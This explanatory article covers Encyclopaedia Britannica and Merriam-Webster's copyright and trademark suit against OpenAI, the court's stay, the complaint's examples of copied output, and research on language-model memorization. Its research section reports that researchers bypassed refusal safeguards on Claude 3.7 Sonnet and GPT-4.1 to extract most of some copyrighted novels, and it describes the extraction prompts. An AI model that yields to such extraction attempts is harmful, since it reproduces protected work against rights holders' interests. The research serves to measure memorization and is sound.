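# Copied output and lost traffic in Britannica and Merriam-Webster's lawsuit against OpenAI

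## The lawsuit and what it alleges

*Encyclopaedia Britannica v. OpenAI* is a copyright and trademark lawsuit about ChatGPT. Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc. and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster filed it on 13 March 2026 in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (case number 1:26-cv-02097). They accuse OpenAI of copying nearly 100,000 online articles, encyclopedia entries and dictionary definitions without permission. They also allege that ChatGPT gives users near-verbatim copies of this material and that its answers keep users away from the publishers' websites. No court has ruled on these allegations, because the judge paused the case less than six weeks after it was filed.

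Britannica's encyclopedia dates to the late 18th century, and Knobloch's *Copyright* describes Merriam-Webster as the oldest dictionary publisher in the United States. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and now sells its products through a for-profit subsidiary. The complaint is 44 pages long, according to Courthouse News' *Reference giants launch copyright fight against OpenAI*, and the publishers filed it after seeking a licensing deal with OpenAI without success. They want unspecified money damages and a court order blocking the alleged conduct, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

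OpenAI is one of three AI companies that Britannica has sued. Britannica and Merriam-Webster also sued Perplexity, which offers an "answer engine" in place of an ordinary search engine (Britannica, 2025). On 4 December 2026 Britannica sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in federal court in Delaware. It wants the court to order the destruction of any Claude models and training sets built with its articles, according to Entangled Text's *Encyclopaedia Britannica sues Anthropic, saying Claude repeats its articles* (2026).

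The publishers explain their lost traffic by comparing ChatGPT with search engines. A search engine returns links, and a reader who wants to know more has to click through to a website, where the publisher can sell a subscription or show an advertisement. ChatGPT returns a finished answer. In the complaint, the publishers allege that "ChatGPT starves web publishers, like [the] Plaintiffs, of revenue" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They also allege near-verbatim copying, but evidence for one allegation is not automatically evidence for the other. An answer in new words may satisfy a reader who would otherwise have opened Britannica's page, and a word-for-word copy may reach someone who would never have gone there.

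### Memorization and retrieval

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which takes in the text so far as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. To train a model, a developer has it predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable.

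Training mostly gives a model general knowledge, such as grammar, common facts, and the usual structure of an encyclopedia entry. But if a passage appears many times in the training data, the weights can fit it so closely that, given the opening words, the model assigns a very high probability to each word that follows. Memorization is this capacity to reproduce a passage from the training data without looking it up.

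Long matches are stronger evidence of memorization than short ones. Suppose a model has not memorized a passage but predicts it well, giving the correct next token a probability of 0.9 at every step, and the software picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The chance of reproducing 100 tokens in a row is then 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 3 in 100,000. If the probability at each step is 0.99, as it might be for a memorized passage, the chance is about 37 percent. Over ten tokens, though, the chance is about 35 percent even at 0.9, and many dictionary definitions are not much longer than that.

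ChatGPT can also copy text that its model never memorized. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system around the model searches the web or a database for documents that look relevant to a question, then adds their text to the model's input along with the question. The model still predicts its answer token by token, but the text it is continuing now includes those documents. It can therefore repeat or paraphrase an article published after its training ended.

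ChatGPT's answers may look the same whether or not it searched the web. If it searched first, a close match with a Britannica page is not evidence that the model memorized the page. If it did not search, memorization is a more likely explanation, although the model may have learned the passage from another website that quoted Britannica. Anyone assessing an example of copied output needs to know which system produced it and whether search was on.

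### Training, retrieval and output

The publishers allege that OpenAI copies their content when it trains its models, when ChatGPT retrieves pages to answer a question, and when ChatGPT delivers the answer. Piracy Monitor's *Encyclopedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster say OpenAI uses their content as clickbait* describes this as three infringements with every user request. That is slightly imprecise, because training is finished before the user types anything and only retrieval and output can recur with each question.

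OpenAI had to copy the articles to train on them, and the publishers say it did so on a mass scale. They also say that one of the resulting models, GPT-4, has "memorized" much of Britannica's copyrighted content, and that the memorized passages are themselves unauthorized copies. On that view, the model itself infringes copyright, regardless of how OpenAI made it.

European courts have disagreed about this idea, as The Decoder's *Encyclopedia Britannica sues OpenAI for training on nearly 100,000 articles without permission* recounts, though their rulings don't bind a judge in Manhattan. In a case that the German music-rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a Munich court found that the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o embodied song lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. The court considered it enough that the models could output the lyrics. But in *Getty Images v. Stability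 AI*, a dispute over an image generator, the UK High Court held that weights store learned patterns and that the model was not an "infringing copy".

The retrieval allegation does not depend on what the model's weights contain. If OpenAI's systems fetch a Britannica article and feed it to a model, they copy it at that moment, and a court could find that copying unlawful even if it found the training lawful.

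The publishers allege that OpenAI's output includes both near-verbatim copies and summaries of their work. *Britannica Sues OpenAI, Alleging Copyright Misuse and Brand Harm* (Ticong, 2026) reports that their examples include the encyclopedia articles "Education" and "Tourism" and the dictionary's entry for "plagiarize". So far, the publishers have examples but no measured rate of copying. They acknowledge that only OpenAI knows the full extent, according to The Next Web's *Encyclopedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster sue OpenAI* (2026).

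From these allegations the publishers draw five counts, four in copyright and one in trademark:

1. Copyright infringement under 17 U.S.C. § 106(1), which gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work. This count covers the copies that OpenAI allegedly makes as inputs for training and for RAG.
2. Copyright infringement under § 106(2), the exclusive right to prepare derivative works, for the outputs that ChatGPT gives its users. The Copyright Act's definition of a derivative work includes an abridgment, so the publishers can direct this count at summaries as well as at near-verbatim text.
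3. Vicarious copyright infringement, which means profiting from somebody else's infringement while having the right and the ability to stop it.
4. Contributory copyright infringement, which means knowingly causing or materially helping somebody else to infringe.
5. False designation of origin and trademark dilution under 15 U.S.C. § 1125, part of the federal trademark statute known as the Lanham Act.

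The vicarious and contributory counts both require an infringer other than OpenAI, presumably the ChatGPT user. The plaintiffs probably included these counts in case a court decides that the user, rather than OpenAI, made the copy.

In the trademark count, the publishers allege that ChatGPT sometimes invents information and attributes it to Britannica or Merriam-Webster, so that users trust it as the work of a careful reference publisher. Invented text does not support the copyright claims, because it matches nothing the publishers wrote. The publishers also object that ChatGPT omits or alters parts of their text while appearing to reproduce it, without disclosing the change, and shows the result beside their trademarks. They argue that these practices confuse users about where the text comes from (false designation of origin) and weaken or tarnish famous names (dilution). The law firm Reed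 Smith points out that such a claim does not require proof that OpenAI copied protected expression, so it could survive even if the training turned out to be lawful. Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* reports that in December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who also has the Britannica case, held in Ziff Davis's suit that a publisher can plead dilution over AI output that carries its famous marks but none of its content. The ruling allowed the claim to proceed, but the facts still have to be proved.

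### OpenAI's reply and the fair use defence

OpenAI disputes the allegations. A spokesperson told reporters that its models "are trained on publicly available data and grounded in fair use". Fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, is the legal defence. "Publicly available" only describes access, and Britannica still owns the copyright in articles that anyone can open for free in a browser. The statement is about training and does not address the pages that ChatGPT retrieves or the wording of its answers. Those are the parts of the case where a reader can most easily compare ChatGPT's text with the original.

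Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for judging fair use. The first is the purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it adds something new and serves a different purpose from the original. The second is the nature of the copyrighted work, since copying from factual writing is generally easier to defend than copying from fiction. The third is the amount and importance of what the defendant took, relative to the whole work. The fourth is market harm, the effect of the use on the market for the copied work or on its value.

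The defendant must prove fair use, and judges weigh the factors together. They can reach different answers for different uses of the same article. For example, they might find that training a model on an encyclopedia entry is fair use but that printing most of the entry in an answer is not.

On the question of purpose, the publishers already argue that ChatGPT merely repackages what it copies. A transformative work, they write, alters the original "with new expression, meaning, or message", a formula close to the one the Supreme Court used in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* in 1994. Their argument is strongest where an answer closely follows an article and serves the same need. It is harder to apply to training alone, because nobody reads a model's weights in place of an encyclopedia. In the older cases, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft say that models "learn" from works and do not reproduce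 them, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Near-verbatim output is hard to reconcile with that position, which is one reason the publishers put so much of it into their complaint.

### The stay

Britannica and Merriam-Webster came late to a large dispute. In April 2025 a federal judicial panel combined a dozen similar suits against OpenAI, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*, and sent them to Judge Stein's court in Manhattan. The combined cases are called the OpenAI multidistrict litigation, in which one judge handles the pretrial work for all of them. By March 2026 the parties had almost finished discovery, the stage at which each side must give evidence to the other. *Encyclopaedia Britannica, Merriam-Webster Dictionary sue OpenAI*, a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright suits,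 predicted that the new case would join the others and then stop.

Judge Stein ordered the publishers to explain by 15 April why he should not stay, or pause, their suit. He gave the same order to Gracenote, which had also just sued OpenAI. On 21 April 2026 he approved a stay that both sides had agreed to. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein grants stay, putting on shelf copyright suits* reproduces the terms. All proceedings and deadlines stop until he decides the summary judgment motions in the other active cases. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, available where the important facts are not in real dispute. Within 30 days of that decision, the parties must file a joint status report proposing a case management conference and any further steps that make sense given the decision. Until then, either side may ask him to lift the stay for good cause.

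The parties to the older cases asked for summary judgment in September 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the publishers among them assert rights in 10.8 million works. That is roughly a hundred times the number of articles in Britannica's complaint. On 6 November Judge Stein approved the filing of 56 briefs from outside groups. As of 11 November he had not yet ruled, so the 30-day period had not started. As of late July 2026, the running page on the Britannica case at Chat GPT Is Eating the World listed no development after the stay.

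During the pause, Britannica and Merriam-Webster cannot use discovery in their own case to find out how often ChatGPT repeats their text to ordinary users, and OpenAI's lawyers have no occasion to test the examples in the complaint. A decision in the older cases may resolve much of the dispute over whether training is fair use, but it will not establish what ChatGPT did with a particular encyclopedia article or dictionary definition.

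## The examples of copied output in the complaint

Press accounts describe four examples of copied output in the complaint, involving Britannica's articles "Education" and "Tourism", Merriam-Webster's definition of "plagiarize", and a Britannica list of quotations about the 1804 duel in which Aaron Burr killed Alexander Hamilton. The publishers set responses from OpenAI's models beside their own text. According to an extract from The Verge reposted in beSpacific's *Encyclopedia Britannica suing OpenAI for allegedly “memorizing” its content with ChatGPT*, entire passages appear to match word for word.

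The publishers allege that the answers in these examples are infringing copies. They also need the answers as evidence that OpenAI trained on their work, because they have not seen its training data. According to *Britannica and Merriam-Webster*, a post on Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, they otherwise infer this from OpenAI's public statements and from known datasets such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. ChatGPT-5.2 wrote that post, so any detail that appears only there needs checking against the complaint.

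Whether the text came from the model's weights or from a web search matters mainly for the second purpose, as evidence about training.

### "Education" and "Tourism"

The two encyclopedia articles are the publishers' main evidence of memorization. Ticong reports that GPT-4 allegedly produced near-verbatim text from both. The prompt reportedly gave the article's title and told the model to "write the correct body" of the original. Only Pascal's Chatbot Q&As gives this wording.

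That wording makes a model more likely to reproduce an article it has memorized. If a user asks for an essay on tourism, a model can produce many acceptable texts, and there is no particular reason for it to produce Britannica's. If the user asks for the correct text of an existing article and the model has memorized it, the article's words become the most probable continuation. A model that has not memorized the article will usually invent one in a similar style.

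*The New York Times* used a different method when it sued OpenAI in December 2023. For each of the one hundred examples in an exhibit, it split an article in two, gave GPT-4 the first part, and compared the model's continuation with the rest (The New York Times, 2023). The exhibit includes every article's web address and prompt, so OpenAI could try to repeat each test. If Britannica's prompts contained only a title, they gave GPT-4 much less help than the *Times* did, because the model had to produce the opening of the article as well as continue it, with no sample of the author's prose to imitate.

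A long exact match is hard to explain unless the model has memorized the passage, even if the publishers' lawyers tried a prompt many times and kept the best result. At the earlier figure of 3 in 100,000 for 100 tokens in a row, a model that predicts the passage well but hasn't memorized it would have less than a 3 percent chance of producing even one such match in a thousand attempts. Repeated attempts can more easily produce short matches, or longer ones broken up by changes of wording.

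Retrieval could explain these examples only if GPT-4 could search the web during the test. ChatGPT can search on its own, but a model prompted through OpenAI's programming interface (API) can search only if the developer adds that feature. The press accounts name the model but do not say whether the testers used ChatGPT or the API. The publishers still present the examples as memorization. In a passage that beSpacific quotes, they allege that GPT-4 "will output near-verbatim copies of significant portions on demand".

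The tests' main limitation is that they relied on asking ChatGPT for the correct body of an encyclopedia article, which few people would do. A student is more likely to ask when mass tourism began or request a summary for an essay. Someone who wanted to read Britannica without visiting its website might ask for an article by name, but there is no evidence yet of how many people do. These two examples are evidence that extraction worked on GPT-4, but they provide little evidence of how often memorized text appeared in ordinary conversations.

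GPT-4 was also an old model by the time of the lawsuit. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. The company replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, more than ten months before the publishers sued in March 2026, but kept GPT-4 available to developers through the API. The examples can still support a claim about past copying, or the claim that the model itself is an unauthorized copy. But they cannot show that ChatGPT was still giving users this text when the suit began, because a later model may have memorized different passages or may refuse the same prompt.

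The publishers may have chosen GPT-4 partly because of the deadline for suing. The Copyright Act gives an owner three years to sue after a claim arises, and the publishers filed one day before the third anniversary of GPT-4's release.

### The definition of "plagiarize"

For the dictionary example, the publishers asked ChatGPT, "How does Merriam-Webster define plagiarize?" It allegedly answered with a definition identical to the dictionary's, according to Angelo (2026), in *The dictionaries are suing OpenAI for ‘massive’ copyright infringement*. Ticong specifies that the definition matches the one in the print dictionary. The publishers add that they have registered the dictionary with the US Copyright Office.

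It is hard to tell from this example whether the model memorized the definition or ChatGPT looked it up. Merriam-Webster's first sense of the verb is only about twenty words long, and universities quote it in their guides to academic honesty, so a model could have learned it without training on a Merriam-Webster page. ChatGPT could just as easily have found it through a web search. The match with the print edition doesn't rule out a search, because Merriam-Webster also publishes its definitions online.

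The question asks for Merriam-Webster's own definition, so the most accurate reply is an exact quotation. A loose paraphrase credited to Merriam-Webster would avoid the copying but expose OpenAI to the trademark complaint about altered text. OpenAI could avoid both problems by buying a licence or by linking to the dictionary's website instead, which are roughly the outcomes the publishers want.

The dictionary definition is weak evidence of memorization, but it is the most relevant of the four examples to the claim about lost readers. Merriam-Webster's website provides definitions for free on pages where it can show advertisements, and a user who gets a complete definition from ChatGPT has little reason to go there. Whether copyright protects a single definition and whether this user would have visited the site without ChatGPT's answer are separate questions.

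### The Hamilton-Burr list

In the fourth example, the prompt was the Britannica headline "10 Things You Need to Know About the Hamilton-Burr Duel", with the addition "According to Hamilton's Burr" (apparently the character in the musical *Hamilton*). ChatGPT allegedly returned the quotations that Britannica's editors had chosen, in the same order and with the same cuts. The response also included a statement that Britannica had fact-checked the article, Angelo reports.

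Here the publishers claim copyright in the selection and arrangement of the quotations, which does not require them to have written the quoted words. If copyright protects that selection and arrangement, a list can infringe even if ChatGPT writes its own introduction and linking sentences.

Coincidence is not a realistic explanation for such a match, because two writers working independently are unlikely to choose the same quotations and cut them at the same words. The matching order is weaker evidence. Ten quotations can be put in about 3.6 million orders, but anyone telling the story of a duel would probably tell it chronologically, which leaves far fewer plausible ones.

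Retrieval seems the more likely source. Searching for a headline leads almost directly to the page. Britannica also prints a fact-checking credit on its article pages, and a system that fetched the page could have picked it up, which could explain the remark about fact-checking. But a model could also have memorized the headline and the credit from a copy of the page in its training data. OpenAI's record of the conversation, if it kept one, should show whether ChatGPT searched before answering.

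If ChatGPT searched the web for this answer, the example is relevant to the publishers' allegation about RAG, but is not evidence of what GPT-4 memorized. ChatGPT usually links to its sources when it searches the web, and a reader who follows the link still reaches Britannica. The press accounts do not say whether this answer included a link.

An ordinary user might write this prompt, though probably not often. Someone who saw the headline in search results or on social media could paste it into ChatGPT to avoid opening the page. But someone curious about the duel would be more likely to ask why Burr shot Hamilton. ChatGPT could draw on many histories to answer that question, and its answer would not be especially likely to follow Britannica's list.

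### How often and how much

In the complaint, as quoted by The Next Web, the publishers say that ChatGPT's responses "often contain verbatim or near-verbatim reproductions, summaries, or abridgements" of copyrighted work. Because "often" covers all three kinds of text, the sentence could be true if ChatGPT frequently summarized Britannica but rarely reproduced it word for word. According to Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II*, the publishers say only that invented text carrying their trademarks "sometimes" appears.

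None of the press accounts gives the number of prompts the publishers tried, so the four examples do not show how often copying occurs. A tester would expect to find four examples in eight attempts if copying occurred half the time, or in 4,000 attempts if it occurred once in 1,000. The complaint could look the same in both cases, although the first rate would suggest a routine feature of the product and the second a rare fault.

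The *Times* faced this objection over the hundred examples in its own suit. In its February 2024 motion to dismiss parts of that suit, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get them. Even if that figure was right, the long matches would still exist, and the figure would mainly affect the estimate of how often copying happens.

A more informative test would start with a random sample from the nearly 100,000 works in the suit. The testers would run the same few prompts on each work, with search on and with search off, and report both failures and successes. Some prompts would be ordinary questions about the article's subject. The results would show how often the text can be extracted and give a rough idea of what a curious reader receives, though only records of real conversations could show how often people ask such questions. The publishers did not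 have to run such a study before suing. A complaint has to set out a plausible claim, and a few clear examples may be enough for that.

It is also unclear how much text ChatGPT allegedly reproduced. The publishers refer to "significant portions" and The Verge to entire passages, but neither phrase gives a word count. The third fair use factor depends partly on the proportion of the work that was copied, and 300 matching words could be most of a short entry but a small fraction of a long survey article such as "Education". For the dictionary, the proportion depends on whether the work is the single definition, which ChatGPT allegedly returned whole, or the entire dictionary, of which that definition is a minute part.

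In their trademark count, the publishers allege that some copies are incomplete or altered. This is compatible with their copyright claims, since a copy can be close enough to infringe and still omit an important qualification. However, a copy described as "near-verbatim" may not reproduce a whole article. To judge an example, readers need to see the omissions marked as well as the matching words.

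OpenAI has not publicly answered the examples one by one. In its statement to reporters, as Angelo and Courthouse News quote it, OpenAI neither denies that the models produced the text nor objects to how the publishers wrote their prompts. These omissions don't amount to an admission, because companies rarely argue over individual exhibits in a press statement, and the stay came before OpenAI had to contest them in court.

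### The suits against Perplexity and Anthropic

Britannica and Merriam-Webster had already made similar allegations against Perplexity on 10 September 2025, in the same Manhattan court. They accused it of "massive copying" and "cannibalizing traffic", according to Bloomberg Government's *Britannica, Merriam-Webster Sue Perplexity AI Over Scraping* (2025). The complaint against OpenAI repeats both phrases but alleges copying on a larger scale, which Courthouse News put at hundreds of thousands of articles.

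The main technical difference is that Perplexity's product is built around retrieval. The publishers allege that its bot crawls and scrapes websites to supply the "answer engine". If Perplexity's answer matches a Britannica page, the obvious explanation is that the system retrieved the page, and the publishers do not have to prove that a model memorized anything. The Hamilton-Burr example against OpenAI is similar, but the importance of the "Education" and "Tourism" examples depends on GPT-4 having produced the text from its weights.

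The suit against Perplexity also alleges false attribution. Reed Smith describes it as a dispute over hallucinations, or invented text, presented as authoritative citations. Search does not remove that risk, since a model can misstate a page it has just been given.

Ticong reported that the Perplexity case was still going on as of March 2026. Judge Stein's stay of the OpenAI suit does not stop the Perplexity case, so a court could consider the publishers' arguments about retrieval there before the OpenAI suit resumes. The court's findings about Perplexity's crawler would not establish how ChatGPT obtains or stores pages, but its legal reasoning might apply to the OpenAI suit.

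The newer suit, against Anthropic, reportedly includes both kinds of evidence. According to Entangled Text, Britannica's complaint cites near-verbatim output from two Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.7, and a Claude web answer that copied a Hamilton-Burr list. Britannica reportedly objects to training, real-time retrieval and the answers themselves, much as it does in the OpenAI case. Entangled Text sells AI writing software and runs a news blog, so its report is a weaker source for these details than the complaint or a major news outlet would be.

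If the report is accurate, the models differ from those in the OpenAI complaint. Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 are much newer than GPT-4, so near-verbatim output from them would be evidence that the problem did not end with the models of 2023. It would not be evidence that OpenAI's newer models do the same, because Anthropic trains its models separately and may use different data and different filters to block copied text.

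The Hamilton-Burr list's return may mean that it is easy to get out of more than one company's product, which would make sense if each system can fetch the page from the web. But the list would also reappear if Britannica's lawyers reused an example that had worked before. Two successes with the same article provide little evidence about the tens of thousands of other articles in the suits.

The case against Anthropic was one day old on 5 December 2026, so the company did not yet have to answer the examples in court. Federal rules normally give a defendant 21 days to respond after being served with the complaint, or longer if it waives formal service.

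## What tests of language models show about verbatim recall

Computer scientists have been extracting training data from language models since at least 2021. They have rules for how long a match must be to count, and the better studies report failures as well as successes. Most of these tests use novels or news articles, so the results apply only indirectly to an encyclopedia or a dictionary.

### How researchers measure a match

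*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. A researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

Longer prompts recover more memorized text because they identify the passage more precisely. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested a model with six billion weights on a sample that over-represented repeated text. They extracted 33 percent of the sequences with 50-token prompts and 65 percent with 450-token prompts.

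*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the field's minimum for claiming that a model memorized a passage, since shorter matches may be coincidences. At the earlier probability of 0.9 for each token, a model that has not memorized a passage would reproduce 50 tokens about once in 200 attempts, but a 20-word definition (roughly 27 tokens) about once in 17. The definition of "plagiarize" in the complaint is too short to meet this minimum on its own.

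For longer texts, researchers also report the share of the work that the model reproduced. To calculate it, they have to decide how long a match must be to count and how many changed words to allow.

Suppose an encyclopedia has a 500-word entry on a lake. A tester gives the model the first 50 words and asks for the remaining 450. The answer matches the entry for 120 words, changes one word, and then matches for another 60. It also contains 15 scattered matches of six words each. The longest exact run is 120 words. If the tester ignores the changed word, the near-verbatim passage has 180 matching words, or 40 percent of the 450. Counting the scattered matches raises the total to 270 words, or 60 percent.

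The tester then needs a control, a similar text that the model cannot have memorized, such as an entry of the same length that the encyclopedia published after the model's training ended. Suppose the model produces no long match with this entry, but phrases such as "on the eastern shore of the" give 14 matches of six words, or 19 percent of the text. Ordinary English could then account for nearly all of the difference between 40 and 60 percent. The 180-word passage would still be strong evidence of memorization.

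Some researchers doubt extraction as evidence because models can also reproduce word for word text that was not in their training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) answers this objection with a stricter control, comparing the probability that a model assigns to a training passage with the probabilities it assigns to similar passages from outside the training data. A passage counts as extracted only if its probability exceeds the threshold set by the outside text. Researchers can also fool themselves by putting the answer in the prompt, because the chatbot can then copy the text instead of recalling it.

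A recent dispute shows how much these choices can change a headline figure. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that commercial models, after further training on novels, reproduced up to 85–90 percent of some copyrighted books. As Cooper explains, that measure counts matches as short as five words and pools 100 answers for each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could have rebuilt short phrases from words in the prompt. The researchers did not test books published after the models' training. When they tested a version of GPT-4o further trained on synthetic stories, it scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, even though its longest match was 18 words. The 85–90 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that the models can reproduce most of a book. However, the longest unbroken match in the study was about 460 words, and Cooper accepts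 the long matches as genuine.

### News articles and OpenAI's models

Many of the matches in *The New York Times*'s exhibit of 100 GPT-4 examples run to hundreds of words, so they easily pass the length test. In its February 2024 motion, OpenAI objected that the *Times* had prompted GPT-4 with portions of the articles it wanted it to reproduce, and wrote that "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way." OpenAI added that virtually all of the passages already appeared on multiple public websites.

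The first objection is reasonable if the question is how often readers receive copied articles. It does little to rebut the claim that GPT-4 had memorized the articles, because the opening of an article does not contain the words of its second half.

In *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024), Freeman and colleagues tested models on news articles and found it harder to elicit memorized text from OpenAI's models than from those of Meta, Mistral and Anthropic. They also found that memorization rose markedly in models with more than 100 billion weights. OpenAI and Anthropic had both trained their models to refuse requests for memorized text, and both used filters that checked the output for copied text. OpenAI's result may therefore reflect its safeguards as much as what its models had memorized.

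Other work from 2024 supports that reading. Cooper recounts that Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr recovered pieces of *Times* articles from a modified version of ChatGPT's model. The researchers counted only text from the model's earlier training, so the passages had to be in the weights before the modification.

### Whole books from commercial models

By 2025 researchers had extracted an entire *Harry Potter* novel, nearly word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford and Yale then tested whether the same was possible with four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025 they tried 13 books, 11 of them under US copyright. Llama was known to have memorized most of the 13 heavily.

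The researchers gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue with the original text. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more until the model refused, reached the end of the book, or used up the budget. They supplied no more of the book's text themselves. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request, but Claude and GPT-4.1 had safeguards that the researchers bypassed.

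To score the output, the researchers joined exact matches separated by only a few words and discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. They then divided the remaining matching words by the length of the book. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Safeguards bypassed at the start | Share of book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
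|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Chance cannot explain passages of this length. But the results varied greatly from book to book. Claude reproduced more than 94 percent of four books, including George Orwell's *1984*, but most of the experiments recovered 10 percent or less. None of the four models got past the first step with Courtney Milan's romance novel *The Duchess War*. They also failed with the control, a novel published in July 2025, after all four had finished training.

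GPT-4.1's score of 4.0 percent still represents about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. The researchers recovered more text across the books they tested when they tried again from the start of each chapter, so the first figure understates what the model had memorized. For *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 scored zero but wrote scenes with the same characters and events in different words. The score doesn't count such text, but a court might consider it in a copyright case.

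Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the companies by these figures, because they used different settings for each model and mostly reported the best run. They disclose that Cooper worked for Microsoft, OpenAI's co-defendant in the *Times* case, until December 2025.

For Britannica, the study makes it more plausible that an OpenAI model could hold long passages of a published work. It gives little evidence of which encyclopedia articles GPT-4 memorized, since the researchers deliberately chose famous books. The practical obstacles would be smaller for an encyclopedia. Few people would spend $120 on a chatbot's copy of a novel they could buy for less, but a 500-word entry fits in a single answer. If a model refused only after producing a whole chapter, it would be too late to block an entry that short.

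### Repetition and widely copied definitions

Language models are likely to memorize *Harry Potter* partly because so many copies and quotations of it exist. *ParaPO* (2025), summarizing earlier research, lists repetition in the training data and model size among the main influences on memorization. Training on other text can make a model less accurate at predicting a passage, but training on another copy of the passage improves its accuracy again. A larger model has more weights to adjust, so it can fit one passage closely while losing less accuracy on other text.

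The rate at which a model reproduces a text can rise much faster than the number of copies in its training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy.

Developers can reduce memorization by deleting duplicates before training, according to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models. Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, cut the frequency of memorized output about tenfold. But their tool for finding exact repeats looked for strings of at least 50 tokens, so a filter like that would miss a 20-word definition quoted on a thousand otherwise different pages.

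Merriam-Webster's definitions of common words are therefore good candidates for memorization. They are short, they change slowly, and other websites quote them word for word. Those quotations also make it hard to tell where a model learned a definition, such as the one for "plagiarize" that universities quote. OpenAI made much the same point about the *Times* articles.

This does not defeat the copyright claim, because copying protected text from somebody else's website is still copying. But an exact match with a widely quoted definition would be weak evidence that OpenAI took text from Merriam-Webster's site, and even weaker evidence that it took the whole dictionary. Matches with material that other sites rarely quote, such as entries for obscure words or the dictionary's usage notes, would be better evidence. Britannica could look for wording that appeared only in one dated version of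 an online article.

There appears to be no published extraction test on Merriam-Webster's definitions, Britannica's articles or any other commercial reference work. Some training collections that researchers study include Wikipedia, but its articles are free to copy and appear all over the web, so they are a poor substitute for Britannica's. *ParaPO* notes that models show more memorization on factual tasks than on reasoning tasks. This suggests that reference works may be vulnerable, but it doesn't measure how vulnerable they are.

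A test on definitions would be feasible even though they are short. Cooper allows that short matches can add up to valid evidence if the researcher has a suitable control, and the new words that Merriam-Webster regularly adds could provide one. A tester could switch search off and ask the model for 1,000 old definitions and 1,000 that Merriam-Webster wrote after its training ended. If the model matched 40 percent of the old ones exactly and 2 percent of the new ones, coincidence would be a poor explanation for the difference. The comparison would be imperfect because new entries are often slang or technical terms, which may be harder for a model to define at all.

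### Whether the model contains a copy

Britannica alleges that the passages GPT-4 memorized are themselves unauthorized copies. The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is "fixed" and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the aid of a machine. A hard disk that holds a film fits that definition, although nobody can see the film in its ones and zeros. A language model is a harder case because no identifiable part of its weights is the article on tourism, and whether the model reproduces the article depends on the prompt and often on chance.

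OpenAI made a version of this argument in the GEMA case in Munich, which concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. According to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, OpenAI said its models reflect statistical patterns and do not store specific texts. That is a fair description of how a model treats most of its training data. It is less persuasive for a lyric the model can reproduce, because the patterns then contain enough information to rebuild that lyric.

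The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. PwC's *LG München* recounts that the judges compared the lyrics in the training data with the models' output and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. They held that the models' parameters contained the complete texts and that this was a reproduction. They also held that the lyrics ChatGPT gave to users infringed copyright. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court rejected OpenAI's reliance on the German exception for text and data mining, which permits some copying for automated analysis.

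The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and their output, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI also had to disclose the extent of the copying and the revenue from it, and to compensate GEMA (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and a case tracker's entry on *GEMA v. OpenAI* still listed the appeal as pending in the Munich Higher Regional Court on 1 September 2026.

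Jakub Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" too far and undermined the text-mining exception. He considers memorization an incidental result of training. If it counts as infringement, permission to analyse texts may be of little use to a developer who can't predict which texts the model will memorize.

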